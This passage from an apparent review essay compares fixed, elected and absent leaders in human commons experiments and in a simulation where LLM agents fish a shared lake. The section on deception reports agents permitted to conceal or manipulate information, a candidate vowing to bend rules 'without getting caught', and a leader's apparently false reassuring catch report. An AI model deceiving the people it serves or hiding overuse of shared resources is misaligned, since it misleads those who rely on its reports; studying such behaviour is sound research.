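Even with a long future ahead, a leader faces a much greater temptation to cheat than an ordinary member does. In a leaderless team where everyone works, a member who shirks gains 15 points. A leader who has been sharing 960 points equally gains 720 by taking them all. When the game has no fixed end and any cheating ends cooperation for good, a member of the leaderless team will stay honest if points next round are worth at least 11% as much to them as points now. For the leader, the threshold is 86%. But a leaderless team needs all four members to be patient enough, while a team with a leader needs only the leader to be.

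The comparison favours the leaders because the leaderless teams could neither talk to nor fine one another, whereas Ostrom's most successful groups could do both. Randomly chosen leaders have so far outperformed only groups with no means of governing themselves. The leaders also knew exactly who had worked, which the ruler who issues fines in the herders' game may not know.

### Leaders who punish

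In the experiment by van der Heijden and colleagues, teams earned their income by working and had no stock to exhaust. They describe another experiment, by Vyrastekova and van Soest, that is closer to the fishing game. Players drew on a common pool, and one person acted as a police officer. The officer could try to collect fines from those who took too much and keep the money. Overharvesting fell substantially. However, the officer could not fine anyone who had kept within the limit, so the experiment ruled out the most obvious abuse of power.

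In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (2015), Kosfeld and Rustagi studied how the leaders of groups that manage forests in Ethiopia use the power to punish. The leaders took part in a cooperation game in which they could punish the players. Although they all faced the same situation, they punished in very different ways. Leaders who emphasised equality and efficiency tended to come from groups whose forests were doing well, while those who punished indiscriminately came from groups with relatively poor forests.

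Kosfeld and Rustagi studied leaders who already held office rather than assigning leaders at random. Their results therefore concern leadership style and can't show whether appointing a leader helps. Even the link between style and the forest's condition might partly reflect the forest's effect on the leader, if a failing forest makes a leader harsher.

Weak punishment can be harmful too. Van Vugt and De Cremer cite an experiment by Tenbrunsel and Messick in which people cooperated less under weak penalties than under none. A leader who announces a catch limit but barely enforces it might do more damage than one who only asks for restraint.

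### What if the leader is bad?

The most serious objection to a fixed leader is that the group cannot remove a bad one. Two of the ten Tilburg teams spent all 15 rounds under leaders who never established a fair way of sharing. These teams averaged 484 and 512 points a round, barely above the 480 that a team earns if nobody works. A group that picks its leader by lot has no protection against getting a leader like these.

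Members may also hesitate to criticise a leader with power over them. Kopelman and colleagues review experiments by Massey and colleagues on how people judge someone who breaks the rules for using a shared resource and then tries to justify it. When the offender had more power, others judged the act more favourably in public but not in private. A fixed leader who overfishes might therefore hear few complaints, even if everyone resents the overfishing.

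Many leaders restrain themselves without any threat of removal. Two of the Tilburg leaders restrained themselves until the end of the game, and six others did for most of it, probably out of self-interest. Bad leadership also did less harm than one might expect. The worst team with a leader earned 484 points a round, compared with 464 for the worst team without one.

But the Tilburg followers had a defence that fishers may lack. They could stop working and keep their 120 points, which left the leader with almost nothing to take. On the lake, a fisher who stays at home leaves more fish for the leader. Fishers can retaliate by overfishing, but if the leader controls their catches, they have no effective response to greed, especially if the leader, like Cox and colleagues' king, may take everything that remains. Hardin's argument seems to require a leader with the power to restrain everyone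 else, but that power also removes one of the main reasons for a selfish leader to behave well.

A group could instead keep a fixed leader and limit the leader's powers. Vyrastekova and van Soest did this by allowing their police officer to fine only those who had taken too much. The experimenters enforced that limit in the laboratory, but a group sharing a real lake would need somebody to enforce it against the leader.

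## The case for an elected leader

An election makes the group responsible for keeping its leader within limits. Members choose the person they expect to serve them best, and they can choose somebody else at the next vote. Supporters hope this gives groups the benefits of a strong leader without leaving them stuck with a bad one for the whole game, as two of the Tilburg teams were.

### Selection, accountability and legitimacy

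The simplest way a vote could help is by selecting a better leader than a lottery would. If it does, the people elected should stand out before the election, for example by having taken less than others when they held no power. A person of the same character chosen by lottery should then lead just as well.

Electing a leader helps only if someone in the group would lead well. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted players into cooperative and uncooperative groups by their behaviour in a public goods game. Even the uncooperative groups contributed a lot when the experimenters imposed monitoring and high punishments, but not when the players had to develop the rules by voting. The players voted on rules rather than leaders, but a group of selfish people might find it just as hard to elect a good leader.

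A vote could also work through accountability, because even a selfish leader may behave well to stay in office. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 1999) contrasts punishing poor performance in this way with selecting good leaders. If accountability matters, the same leader should behave better with another election ahead than in a last term. Voters should also remove bad leaders, but that alone is weak evidence of accountability, because voters who had just learned that a leader was selfish would choose somebody else even if the threat of losing office had never influenced anyone.

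Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, defines legitimacy as the extent to which people feel obliged to follow an authority and accept its right to govern. A vote might create legitimacy because people have given their consent, because the result shows that their neighbours respect the winner, or because the procedure seems fair. If so, followers should obey an elected leader more readily than a leader chosen by lot who acts in the same way, even before either leader has done anything.

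Two sets of experiments help separate these explanations. In a laboratory game in Pittsburgh, the leader made every decision and followers had nothing to obey, so legitimacy could hardly matter. In Uganda, farmers elected a leader only once, so nobody had to worry about re-election.

### An elected leader who decides for everyone

Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, had 216 people, mostly students, play in groups of nine. In each round, every player had 100 tokens to keep or pay into a common fund. Each token in the fund earned every member 0.15 tokens. The group as a whole therefore gained 1.35 tokens for each one paid in, but the payer got back only 0.15. If the group paid in T tokens altogether, a player who had paid x earned

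100 − x + 0.15T.

For the first five rounds, all players decided for themselves, and average payments fell from about 45% of their tokens to 15%. The groups then played at least 15 more rounds. Eight of the 24 groups continued without a leader, and four of those could chat by computer before each round. The other 16 elected a leader every round, and eight of those could chat. The candidate with the most votes won, as in the elections that Faulkner and colleagues held among AI agents. Voters could see each member's average payment from the first five rounds.

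The leader then set a separate payment for each of the nine members, and nobody could refuse. Everyone saw the leader's decisions before the next election. After round 20, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, so no leader knew which election would be the last.

Hamman and colleagues expected that elected leaders would tend toward three outcomes. The table compares these outcomes with that of a group in which nobody pays, and shows the equality index for the players' earnings.

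| Outcome | Earnings per player | Group total | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays everything | 135 | 1,215 | 1 |
| Everyone but the leader pays | Leader 220, others 120 | 1,180 | 0.92 |
| Four pay and five keep their tokens | The four 60, the five 160 | 1,040 | 0.79 |
| Nobody pays | 100 | 900 | 1 |

A leader interested only in the current round would make the other eight pay and keep 100 tokens, earning 220 in total. Even then, each follower would earn 20 tokens more than if nobody paid.

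In groups with neither a leader nor chat, payments fell to about 1% by round 20. Chat raised payments sharply at first, but in the leaderless groups they dropped to 13% by round 20, a steeper fall than in Buckley and colleagues' chat-room game. In groups with elected leaders, average payments stayed above 85% with or without chat. These leaders made everyone pay everything in 72.8% of their decisions.

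### Did the voters choose well?

In the first election, 42% of the players voted for themselves. Of the others, 48% voted for the member who had paid the most in the early rounds, and only 12% for the one who had paid the least. The top contributor won in 10 of the 16 groups, whereas a lottery would have picked that person in about two. Voters clearly used the candidates' records, and the records were informative:

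| Leader's payments before the first election | Decisions made | Average payment set | Made everyone pay everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in the group | 148 | 96.8% | 78.4% |
| In between | 130 | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| Lowest in the group | 42 | 69.8% | 16.7% |

The highest contributors led little better than the middling ones, so groups mainly needed to avoid electing their lowest contributor. Voters were not especially good at this. The lowest contributors were about as likely as the middling ones to win the first election, and the two groups with the worst results had both elected their lowest contributor. Hamman and colleagues suspect that some voters picked the first name on the ballot.

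It is therefore hard to say how much voters' choice of leader mattered. Suppose a lottery had chosen a new leader every round, and each type of leader had behaved as in the table. With one top contributor, seven middling ones and one lowest contributor in each group, the average payment would have been about 92%, the same as under elected leaders. A real lottery would probably have done worse, because the table counts decisions, and good leaders made more of them by staying in office longer. Hamman and colleagues did not test groups with randomly chosen leaders. They show that groups do far better with an elected leader than with none, but much of the gain could come from giving anyone the power to decide for the group.

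Voters usually removed selfish leaders. A leader who had made everyone pay everything won the next election 93.3% of the time, compared with 30% for a leader who had made only the others pay. However, losing office should hardly have worried a purely selfish leader, because the position carried no salary. Such a leader could take 220 tokens once, lose the next election to someone fair and, unless the successor took revenge, go back to earning 135, the same as a fair leader.

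Fear of the voters is therefore a poor explanation for why most leaders behaved well, and their own sense of fairness probably mattered more. Hamman and colleagues also attribute the high payments mainly to selection, and note that the prospect of another election did not deter the lowest contributors.

### Five against four

A leader who does want to stay in office needs to please only a majority. In a group of nine, a leader and four allies can keep all their tokens, make the other four members pay everything and outvote them at every election. Each ally earns 160 tokens, 25 more than under a fair leader, so it has no selfish reason to vote for a change. Leaders who did this won the next election 60% of the time, twice as often as those who exploited everybody.

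One of the chatting groups had paid at or near the maximum until round 12, when its leader proposed such a scheme. "I would always be leader because the vote is 5–4," the leader wrote, and four others agreed. The group followed the scheme in 42.1% of its rounds. The scheme broke down for a while when the leader, angry at one ally for voting for somebody else, tried to punish that ally.

Only two of the 16 groups exploited a minority in this way, and such decisions made up 3.4% of the total. Exploitation may be more common when members vote on the shares themselves. Hamman and colleagues cite an experiment by Walker and colleagues in which 42% of adopted proposals favoured a bare majority. That experiment studied a commons, so its figure may be a better guide to a fishery.

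### When members can refuse to have a leader

Nobody could opt out of the leader's decisions in that experiment. In a follow-up with 12 new groups, Hamman and colleagues let each player choose every round whether to accept an elected leader. The players who accepted then elected a leader from among themselves and had to pay whatever that leader decided. The others made their own decisions but still received their share of the fund. If the other eight members accepted a leader who made them pay everything, a player who stayed out and paid nothing earned 220 tokens, compared with 135 for joining them. Elections therefore faced the second-order dilemma that Ostrom had described for making rules, because each player would prefer to stay out while the others submitted to a leader.

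The six groups that could not talk contributed only 11.4% of their tokens, and none ever contributed everything. The six that could chat averaged 60%, and three of these contributed everything in most rounds. The successful groups agreed that the leader would make everyone contribute everything if all nine accepted, and nothing if anyone stayed out, which removed the advantage of staying out. When only five members of one group accepted, its leader set their contributions to zero and told them that too many people had quit.

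In the first five rounds after elections became possible, none of the chatting groups elected the member who had previously paid the most. They chose their leaders through discussion, and half of the groups still succeeded. For these groups, a plan that everyone trusted seems to have mattered more than the leader's record. The successful groups needed to talk only early on, while the failing ones spent the whole game trying to persuade people to join.

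Groups can also centralise power gradually, without an election. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players give one another their power to punish. Players who cooperated but didn't punish gave their power to members willing to punish for the group's benefit. These groups sustained cooperation, whereas punishment by individual players failed to stop free riding.

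### Elected monitors in Uganda

Guy Grossman and Delia Baldassarri compared elected leaders with leaders chosen by lot in games with more than 1,500 Ugandan farmers from 50 associations. They published the results in *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011) and in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (2012). Both articles appear to describe the same games, so they are not two independent tests. The farmers knew this kind of dilemma well from their associations, which could get better prices by selling everyone's crops together, but only if enough members resisted selling privately to middlemen.

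According to Grossman, about ten farmers took part in each game. In every round, each farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wages, and secretly decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally. A third of the groups played six rounds without a leader. The others played two rounds without a leader, then four with a monitor chosen either by lot or by secret ballot.

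Monitors could spend one coin to take three away from a farmer. They could see how much each farmer had paid but not who the farmer was, so they punished low payments without knowing which neighbour they were punishing. Monitors neither paid into the fund nor received anything from it, and kept their ten coins minus what they spent on punishing.

Farmers without a monitor paid in an average of 4.2 coins over the last four rounds. Those with a randomly chosen monitor paid 4.8, or 15% more, and those with an elected monitor paid 5.2, or 25% more. They paid 9% more with an elected monitor than with a random one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Having a monitor at all accounted for about three-fifths of the total gain, and electing one for the rest. Even with an elected monitor, the farmers paid in only about half their coins, far less than the Pittsburgh players whose leaders set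 the payments directly.

The elected monitors' advantage appeared in the first round after the vote, before they could punish anyone. Farmers also raised their next payment by about one coin after being punished by an elected monitor, compared with 0.6 after being punished by a randomly chosen one. Grossman takes both results as signs of the elected monitors' legitimacy.

He also looked for signs that voters had chosen better monitors. The elected monitors tended to be richer, better educated, male and born in the village. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), a short commentary on the experiment, found this noteworthy. But among the monitors chosen by lot, such traits made no significant difference to how much the farmers paid. The elected monitors had not been especially generous either, paying in an average of 3.5 coins in the last round before the vote, compared with 5.0 for those chosen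 by lot.

Elected monitors might still have been stricter. To check, Grossman paired each elected monitor with a randomly chosen one who had faced a similar set of payments. Both groups punished about equally often, but elected monitors tolerated fewer low payments in some rounds. In the first round with a monitor, the lowest unpunished payment averaged 4.0 coins under elected monitors and 2.9 under randomly chosen ones. Farmers who expected this strictness would have paid more from the start, even if they felt no special duty to obey. Farmers' stronger reaction to punishment by elected monitors is therefore better evidence of legitimacy than their early payments.

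Grossman found a similar pattern outside the game. Members who knew how their association elected its manager were about 12 percentage points more likely to sell crops through it, but this may only be because committed members know more about their association.

### From a common fund to a shared stock

These experiments used public goods games, although other researchers have held elections among forest users, fishers and AI agents who share a stock. Leaders on the lake usually fish too, whereas the Ugandan monitors had no stake in the fund. Nobody could suspect the monitors of punishing for their own gain, which may have helped. *Punishment*, a research review, reports an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, and not if they profited from punishing.

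The comparison with a lottery may also overstate the benefit of elections. *Elections and Collective Action*, a study of traditional leadership in Liberia, points out that laboratory games put people in an unfamiliar setting, where unelected leaders cannot draw on established norms. A village chief can draw on them, so a fishing community that replaced a respected chief with an elected leader might gain much less than 9%, or even lose.

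Mistakes also do more damage when a group shares a stock. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, players received 100 new tokens every round, so a group that removed a selfish leader started afresh. On the lake, a leader who controls the catches can take every fish in a single month, and electing someone else will not bring them back.

Elections might even encourage this. Suppose a selfish leader controls all catches in the lake with eight fishers, where the stock doubles every month, and cares only about the fish caught while in office. The leader can keep the sustainable 50 tons every month and leave the others nothing, or empty the lake for 100 tons at once. If the leader has a chance q of winning each monthly election, the average time in office is 1/(1 − q) months, so conserving the lake yields an average of

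50/(1 − q) tons.

This is more than 100 only if q is above one half. Leaders in Pittsburgh who exploited everyone were re-elected 30% of the time. At that rate it comes to about 71 tons, so the leader would do better to empty the lake. A leader who expected a fair share of the catch after leaving office would have more reason to conserve, but the prospect of defeat would still make next month's fish less valuable to the leader.

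Voters on the lake also have a harder time judging their leader. In Pittsburgh, the best policy was the same every round, and everyone could see whether the leader had followed it. On a lake with uncertain regrowth, the right catch changes with the stock, and even a generous leader can get it wrong. The stock can also shrink under a leader who gets it right, so a month's luck may lead voters to remove a good leader or keep a bad one.

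Winning office may also change how much the leader takes. Hamman and colleagues cite earlier studies by Messick and Samuelson in which leaders gave themselves more of a shared resource than they gave the others, but the participants never interacted or faced repeated elections. De Cremer and van Dijk (2008) found in *Leader-follower effects in resource dilemmas* that elected leaders felt more social responsibility than appointed ones and took about as much as ordinary followers. When they prompted participants to think about social responsibility, appointed leaders behaved like elected ones. A vote could therefore improve a leader's conduct even if it didn't select a better person or create a threat of removal.

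Legitimacy can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier study, *When and why leaders put themselves first* (2005), de Cremer and van Dijk found that legitimate leaders took more from a shared resource than leaders without legitimacy, apparently because they felt entitled to it. People can regard leaders as legitimate for reasons other than an election, such as tradition, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But if winning an election makes some leaders feel entitled to a larger catch, followers may get less fish because they respect the election outcome.

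## How elected, fixed and absent leaders compared among AI agents

Faulkner and colleagues compared elected, fixed and absent leaders among LLM agents that fish from a shared lake. Unlike the Ugandan farmers, these agents have a shared stock that can collapse. The simulation, AgentElect, adds leaders, agendas and elections to GovSim.

### A month on the lake

In a group that holds elections, four of the fishers are candidates and the others are voters. Each cycle of the game represents a month and begins with a campaign, in which every candidate writes an agenda covering principles for sustainable fishing, quota allocation and enforcement. The voters read the agendas in random order, and each votes for one candidate and gives a reason. The candidate with the most votes leads for that month, even without a majority, and the program breaks ties at random.

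All the fishers, including the losing candidates, then see the winning agenda and choose how much to catch. They may exceed the agenda's quota. After the harvest, a discussion of up to 50 remarks begins with the leader's report, and each speaker names the next. The agents then reflect on the discussion and store what they have learned. Before an agent next acts, the program adds ten of that agent's memories to the prompt. A new campaign follows unless the lake has collapsed.

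In a group with a fixed leader, the same agent leads throughout and writes an agenda and a report every month. In one such group, the memories of a voter called Luke included "I voted for Julia", although Julia was the only possible leader. Groups with fixed leaders therefore seem to have held elections with only one candidate.

A leaderless group consists entirely of voters, so nobody writes an agenda. All agents are told in their instructions that they will learn what each fisher caught, but Faulkner and colleagues describe only leaders as seeing and reporting the figures. They do not say whether anyone reports the catches to a leaderless group, as the moderator does in GovSim. If nobody did, these groups lacked the catch figures as well as a leader.

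### The 640 runs

The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Faulkner and colleagues set up eight kinds of group. Three elected leaders from four candidates. The balanced group's candidates were an altruist, a prosocial, an individualist and a competitor. The group leaning towards altruism had an altruist, two prosocials and an individualist, and the group leaning towards competition had a prosocial, two individualists and a competitor. Four other kinds had a fixed leader, one for each of these value orientations, and the last had no leader.

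The agents also received one of two instructions about honesty. The honest version told them to be open about their reasoning and explain it to the others step by step. The deceptive version allowed them to conceal their reasoning or manipulate the information they gave in public.

Groups of eight fishers accounted for 480 runs, with ten runs of each kind of group for every combination of three models and two instructions. Faulkner and colleagues added 160 runs in which GPT-4.1 played all the fishers in groups of 20. When these larger groups held elections, they still had only four candidates, which left 16 voters.

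### How large was the gain?

According to Faulkner and colleagues, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer and harvested 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups. They survived 35.5% longer and harvested 16.7% more than groups with fixed leaders. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The abstract published with the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives the same figures for the comparison with leaderless groups.

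The detailed results show smaller gains. In this table, survival is in cycles, up to six, and harvest is the group's total catch in tons.

| Model, group size and instruction | Survival: elected | Survival: fixed | Survival: none | Harvest: elected | Harvest: fixed | Harvest: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 4.47 | 3.83 | 1.90 | 179 | 167 | 118 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 4.13 | 3.42 | 1.90 | 168 | 153 | 118 |
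| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 5.40 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 178 | 151 | 153 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 3.33 | 3.65 | 3.40 | 133 | 122 | 127 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 5.60 | 3.38 | 1.00 | 161 | 131 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 3.07 | 2.45 | 1.00 | 134 | 118 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 5.73 | 4.62 | 5.90 | 213 | 190 | 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 5.77 | 3.80 | 5.20 | 206 | 166 | 129 |
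| Average | 4.69 | 3.63 | 2.98 | 172 | 150 | 120 |

Each row summarises 80 runs, split in the same way between the kinds of group, so the bottom row is also the average over all 640 runs. On average, groups with elected leaders survived 58% longer than leaderless groups and harvested 43% more. They survived 29% longer than groups with fixed leaders and harvested about 14% more.

Faulkner and colleagues do not explain why their headline figures differ from these. They might have calculated the percentage gain for each row and averaged the results. That method gives 122% for survival, close to their 128.6%, but only 45% for the harvest. The 122% also depends heavily on one row, the honest groups of 20, where survival rose by 460%. Without that row, the average falls to 74%. The gains of 58% and 43% are a safer summary, and they are still large.

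### Where elections helped most

Groups with elections outlasted leaderless groups in six of the eight settings and harvested more in all eight. The size of the gain depended heavily on the model.

The benefit of an elected leader for honest Gemini groups was a larger catch. These groups survived for 5.90 cycles without a leader and 5.73 with an elected one. The game stopped after six cycles, so elections could hardly have lengthened survival. Leaderless groups preserved the lake by fishing very little, catching about 19 tons a cycle. Groups with elected leaders caught about 37 tons, still below the 50 tons that a full lake can replace when its fish double.

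Every leaderless group of 20 fishers destroyed its lake at the first harvest. A full lake holds 100 tons, so when the remaining fish double after each harvest, 20 fishers can sustainably take up to 2.5 tons each. An average catch of 5 tons would be safe for eight fishers, but 20 fishers would take all 100 tons at once.

The leaderless groups began fishing without having talked, because discussion comes after the harvest. Groups with a leader had already read an agenda, which usually included a quota. The large gain from having a leader in the 20-fisher groups may therefore come from having a plan before anyone fishes, regardless of who writes it. Ostrom's leaderless players could agree on a plan before their first decision in the rounds that allowed talk.

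The wording of the instructions may also have helped the leaders. All agents pursue long-run income, but leaders writing an agenda are also told that the community should survive, fish sustainably and share the catch fairly. Leaders pass these aims on in their agendas, whereas members of a leaderless group have to think of them unprompted at the first harvest. Such small additions can have a large effect, as Piatti and colleagues found when one sentence about the sustainable limit lengthened survival by four months.

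A fairer test would let leaderless groups meet before the first harvest, or ask every member to write a plan using the same prompt the leaders received. If these groups did as well as the ones with elected leaders, the benefit would come from planning, not from having somebody in charge.

### Which fixed leader?

The average for fixed leaders includes some very good leaders and some very bad ones. This table averages the results for each kind of group over the eight settings.

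| Kind of group | Survival time | Survival rate | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected, leaning towards altruism | 5.03 | 80% | 164 |
| Elected, balanced | 4.71 | 69% | 175 |
| Elected, leaning towards competition | 4.33 | 61% | 176 |
| Fixed prosocial leader | 5.50 | 86% | 188 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 5.30 | 84% | 170 |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 2.64 | 30% | 141 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 1.08 | 1% | 101 |
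| No leader | 2.98 | 29% | 120 |

Only one of the 80 groups with a fixed competitive leader lasted all six cycles. Excluding these groups raises the average survival time under fixed leaders from 3.63 to 4.48 cycles and shrinks the survival advantage of elections from 29% to about 5%. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader lasted longer than the average group with elections in all eight settings, and harvested more in seven of them.

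Much of the damage under competitive leaders came from their own fishing. They tried to catch an average of 23 to 65 tons a cycle, depending on the setting, and 64.5 tons in the honest Gemini groups. Even if the other seven fishers in those groups had each taken only 5 tons, half a ton would have remained, well below the 5 tons at which the lake collapses. A competitive fisher with no official role might have done the same damage, but Faulkner and colleagues did not put one in a leaderless group, so their results can't separate the harm done by a greedy leader from that done by a greedy member.

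Balanced groups provide the fairest comparison with fixed leaders. Their voters choose among one candidate of each of the four types, while the fixed-leader average is what a group could expect if it kept one randomly chosen type of leader for the whole game. Balanced groups survived for an average of 4.71 cycles, 30% longer than the 3.63 cycles under fixed leaders, and lasted longer in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the deceptive setting with eight GPT-4.1 fishers, where balanced groups lasted 2.60 cycles.

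So elections protected groups from the worst leaders, but a reliably prosocial appointee would have been better still. How reliable would the appointments have to be? Suppose that whoever appoints the leader picks a prosocial one with probability p and a competitive one otherwise. On average, the group then survives for

5.50p + 1.08(1 − p) cycles.

This equals the balanced groups' 4.71 cycles when p is about 0.82. Someone who mistakes a competitive agent for a prosocial one more than about 18% of the time would do better to let the group vote.

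The groups differed in more than their leadership, contrary to what the calculation assumes. Groups with elections contained four agents with assigned values, groups with fixed leaders contained one, and leaderless groups contained none. Candidates who lost an election kept fishing, so voters who rejected a competitive candidate still had to share the lake with it.

These extra personalities could help or harm a group. When the lake is full and its fish double, the sustainable share for four of the eight fishers is 25 tons. In balanced GPT-4o groups under the honest instruction, the four candidates together caught about 28 tons a cycle, because the altruist and the prosocial candidate did not hold back enough to offset the other two. In the corresponding Gemini groups, the four caught about 20 tons.

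Faulkner and colleagues did not test groups in which the same four candidates shared the lake and a lottery chose the leader, a comparison that some experiments with people include. They also did not test groups that elected a leader once and kept that leader. The balanced groups' advantage could therefore come from the voters' choices, the mix of personalities or the chance to change leaders every month.

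### Who won the votes?

Voters preferred unselfish candidates. In balanced groups, prosocial and altruistic candidates received between three and four votes a cycle from the four voters in each group of eight. Competitive candidates often received none.

The models favoured different types of unselfish candidate. GPT-4o voters often chose altruists in balanced groups, especially under the honest instruction. GPT-4.1 voters leaned towards prosocials at first, but altruists gained support in later cycles. Gemini was the least consistent, and its individualistic candidates were competitive in some groups, particularly when agents could deceive.

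A candidate's share of the votes was also closely correlated with the survival of the lake, at about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Faulkner and colleagues take this as a sign that the voters were rational. But the correlation does not show that the votes saved the lake. Survival could also have affected the votes, because only surviving groups held later elections, and altruists tended to do better in those.

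Selfish candidates were easy for voters to identify because they tended to announce their selfishness. The instructions told candidates not to reveal their value orientation, but one honest individualist promised in its agenda to maximise personal gain and create divisions among the other fishers. Candidates with permission to deceive were not much subtler. One such individualist wrote in its agenda, which voters would read, that it would look for ways to bend the rules "without getting caught".

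In one published election, Julia, an altruist, beat Kate, a prosocial agent, by three votes to one. Jack, an individualist, and Emma, a competitor, got no votes. The voter who chose Kate noted that Jack supported strict enforcement while looking for ways to bend the rules in his own favour. The other three voters also rejected Jack and Emma for putting personal gain first, and preferred Julia to Kate because Julia's plan was more detailed.

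These elections therefore show that LLM agents vote against candidates who admit to being selfish, but they are weak evidence that the agents could detect a selfish candidate who campaigned as a conservationist. Voters in Pittsburgh could compare what candidates had paid before anyone was campaigning, whereas the first vote on the lake takes place before anyone has fished, so voters there can judge candidates only by their agendas.

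### What happened when agents could deceive

Groups of every kind survived for less time under the deceptive instruction. The drop was largest in groups with elections, whose average survival fell from 5.30 cycles to 4.08. It fell from 3.93 to 3.33 under fixed leaders and from 3.08 to 2.88 without a leader. GPT-4.1 accounted for nearly all of the fall in groups with elections. Survival fell by about a third of a cycle in GPT-4o's groups and did not fall in Gemini's.

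The published examples offer little support for blaming leaders who hid their overfishing. Faulkner and colleagues print three leaders' reports alongside the true catches, and all three reports give the catches correctly, including two from leaders who had permission to deceive.

The one misleading report came from a competitive leader whose group had tried to take 144 tons from a lake of 100. The leader doubled the 100 tons to 200, subtracted the catch and announced that 56 tons remained. In the game, the harvest comes before the regrowth, so the lake was already empty. Faulkner and colleagues describe the report as an attempt to falsely reassure the group, but a model that put the two steps in the wrong order by mistake would have produced the same figure.

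The honest instruction also asked agents to explain their reasoning step by step, which the deceptive one did not, and this may have helped them work out a safe catch. GPT-4.1's groups of 20 that leaned towards altruism survived for 5.00 cycles under the honest instruction and only 1.50 under the deceptive one, even though three of their four candidates were altruistic or prosocial. The prosocial candidates in the deceptive groups caught an average of 5.9 tons a cycle, more than twice the threshold for a full lake. Agents meant to care about others have little reason to overfish on purpose, so poor calculation may partly explain the shorter survival.

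A leader who lies faces more risk in a group with elections. Rival candidates can attack a false report in the discussion or in their next agendas, and the true figures for each cycle become available later. A fixed leader has no official rivals. But Faulkner and colleagues did not measure how often leaders lied or how often rivals exposed them.

### Losing candidates still had a voice

Winning an election did not give a leader control of the conversation. To measure influence, Faulkner and colleagues drew a network of each group's discussions. They added one to the strength of the link between two agents each time one mentioned the other by name or invited it to speak next.

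In balanced groups, prosocial candidates received links with an average total weight of about 83, compared with about 63 for competitive candidates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No type of candidate stood out as a go-between connecting the other agents either. A third measure gave more weight to links from agents who received many links themselves. In groups leaning towards competition, individualists scored significantly higher on this measure than prosocials, despite losing the elections.

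In one balanced group led by the altruist Julia, a losing candidate, Jack, clearly influenced the outcome. Julia proposed a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, who had caught 20 tons the month before, objected that this would hurt his income and suggested 6 tons. Emma and three of the voters supported his figure in much the same words. Julia offered 5 tons, then 5.5, about a third more than her first proposal, and the discussion ended with one of the voters accepting 5.5.

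But agents also name one another to criticise. In another discussion, the leader, Kate, singled out Jack for catching 10 tons and asked him to explain himself. Jack answered that he would keep aiming for the best outcome for himself as long as the rules were loose. Under the network measure, Kate's rebuke made Jack more influential. Agents may therefore mention a selfish agent often because it has become the group's main problem, not because they find its arguments convincing.

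The agents' language differed more clearly by type. Faulkner and colleagues used another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label what fixed leaders running on GPT-4o said in the discussions. It classified about 72% of prosocial leaders' remarks as cooperative, compared with 36% of competitive leaders'. Competitive leaders relied mostly on logical argument, while prosocial leaders appealed to emotion about twice as often. When agents were allowed to deceive, the cooperative share of altruistic leaders' remarks fell from 74% to 64%, but the other types barely changed. Selfish leaders still sounded selfish when they could have hidden it, as selfish candidates did in their agendas.

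### Better survival under selfish leaders on Mars

Another simulation produced nearly the opposite ranking of leaders. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had LLM agents play Port of Mars, a game about a colony whose members have different jobs. Members pursue personal goals but also have to contribute to the port's shared health. If too few contribute, the colony dies and everyone loses.

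As on the lake, the agents had different value orientations. Colonies survived less often when the leader was strongly prosocial. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that putting such an agent in charge adds little because it already gives nearly as much as it can, while a selfish agent has much more room to improve.

This could work as follows, using invented figures. Suppose each member can give up to 10 units. A prosocial member normally gives 9 but gives 10 as leader, while a selfish member normally gives 2 but gives 6 as leader. The colony gains four units by promoting the selfish member, compared with one for the prosocial member. It therefore does better with the selfish member in charge, even though the prosocial member is still more generous.

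Faulkner and colleagues summarise the finding differently, saying that selfish leaders were better at pressing others to contribute to the colony's survival. If selfish leaders mainly press others to give, they could help the colony while remaining as selfish as before, whereas if they start giving more themselves, the benefit depends on the office changing their behaviour.

Neither mechanism prevented collapse on the lake under competitive leaders, who tried to take such large catches that nearly every group collapsed in the first cycle, before the leader could pressure anyone in a discussion. A selfish member of the Mars colony may contribute nothing, but others can make up for that, whereas one fisher can take most of the lake's stock in a single harvest. In this respect, the colony's game is closer to a public goods game than to a fishery, so its result doesn't give good reason to put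 a competitive agent in charge of a shared stock.

Group membership may also explain part of the difference. When Faulkner and colleagues replaced a prosocial fixed leader with a competitive one, they also replaced a restrained fisher with a greedy one. In the invented example, a colony has the same members whoever leads it, so a selfish leader doesn't add a selfish member. To test whether selfish leaders are worse for a lake, an experimenter would need to keep the same mixture of fishers and change only which of them leads.

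In the Mars simulation, as in the lake experiment, having a leader can help. Slumbers and colleagues found much lower survival in a version they call "unaware" than in one where the leader was announced, and they attribute the difference to the lack of a recognised leader. Recognising a leader may therefore change how a group of LLM agents behaves, apart from anything the leader does. If so, fixed leaders on the lake might also have some effect, particularly if their groups had voted for them on a ballot with only one name.

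## Whether the vote or the person chosen makes the difference

An election can put a better person in charge, and it can also make the rest of the group more willing to follow whoever wins. Faulkner and colleagues cannot separate the two effects in their AI agents, because none of their groups picked its leader at random from the candidates. Several experiments with people come closer to separating them, but their results conflict.

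### The same rule by vote and by decree

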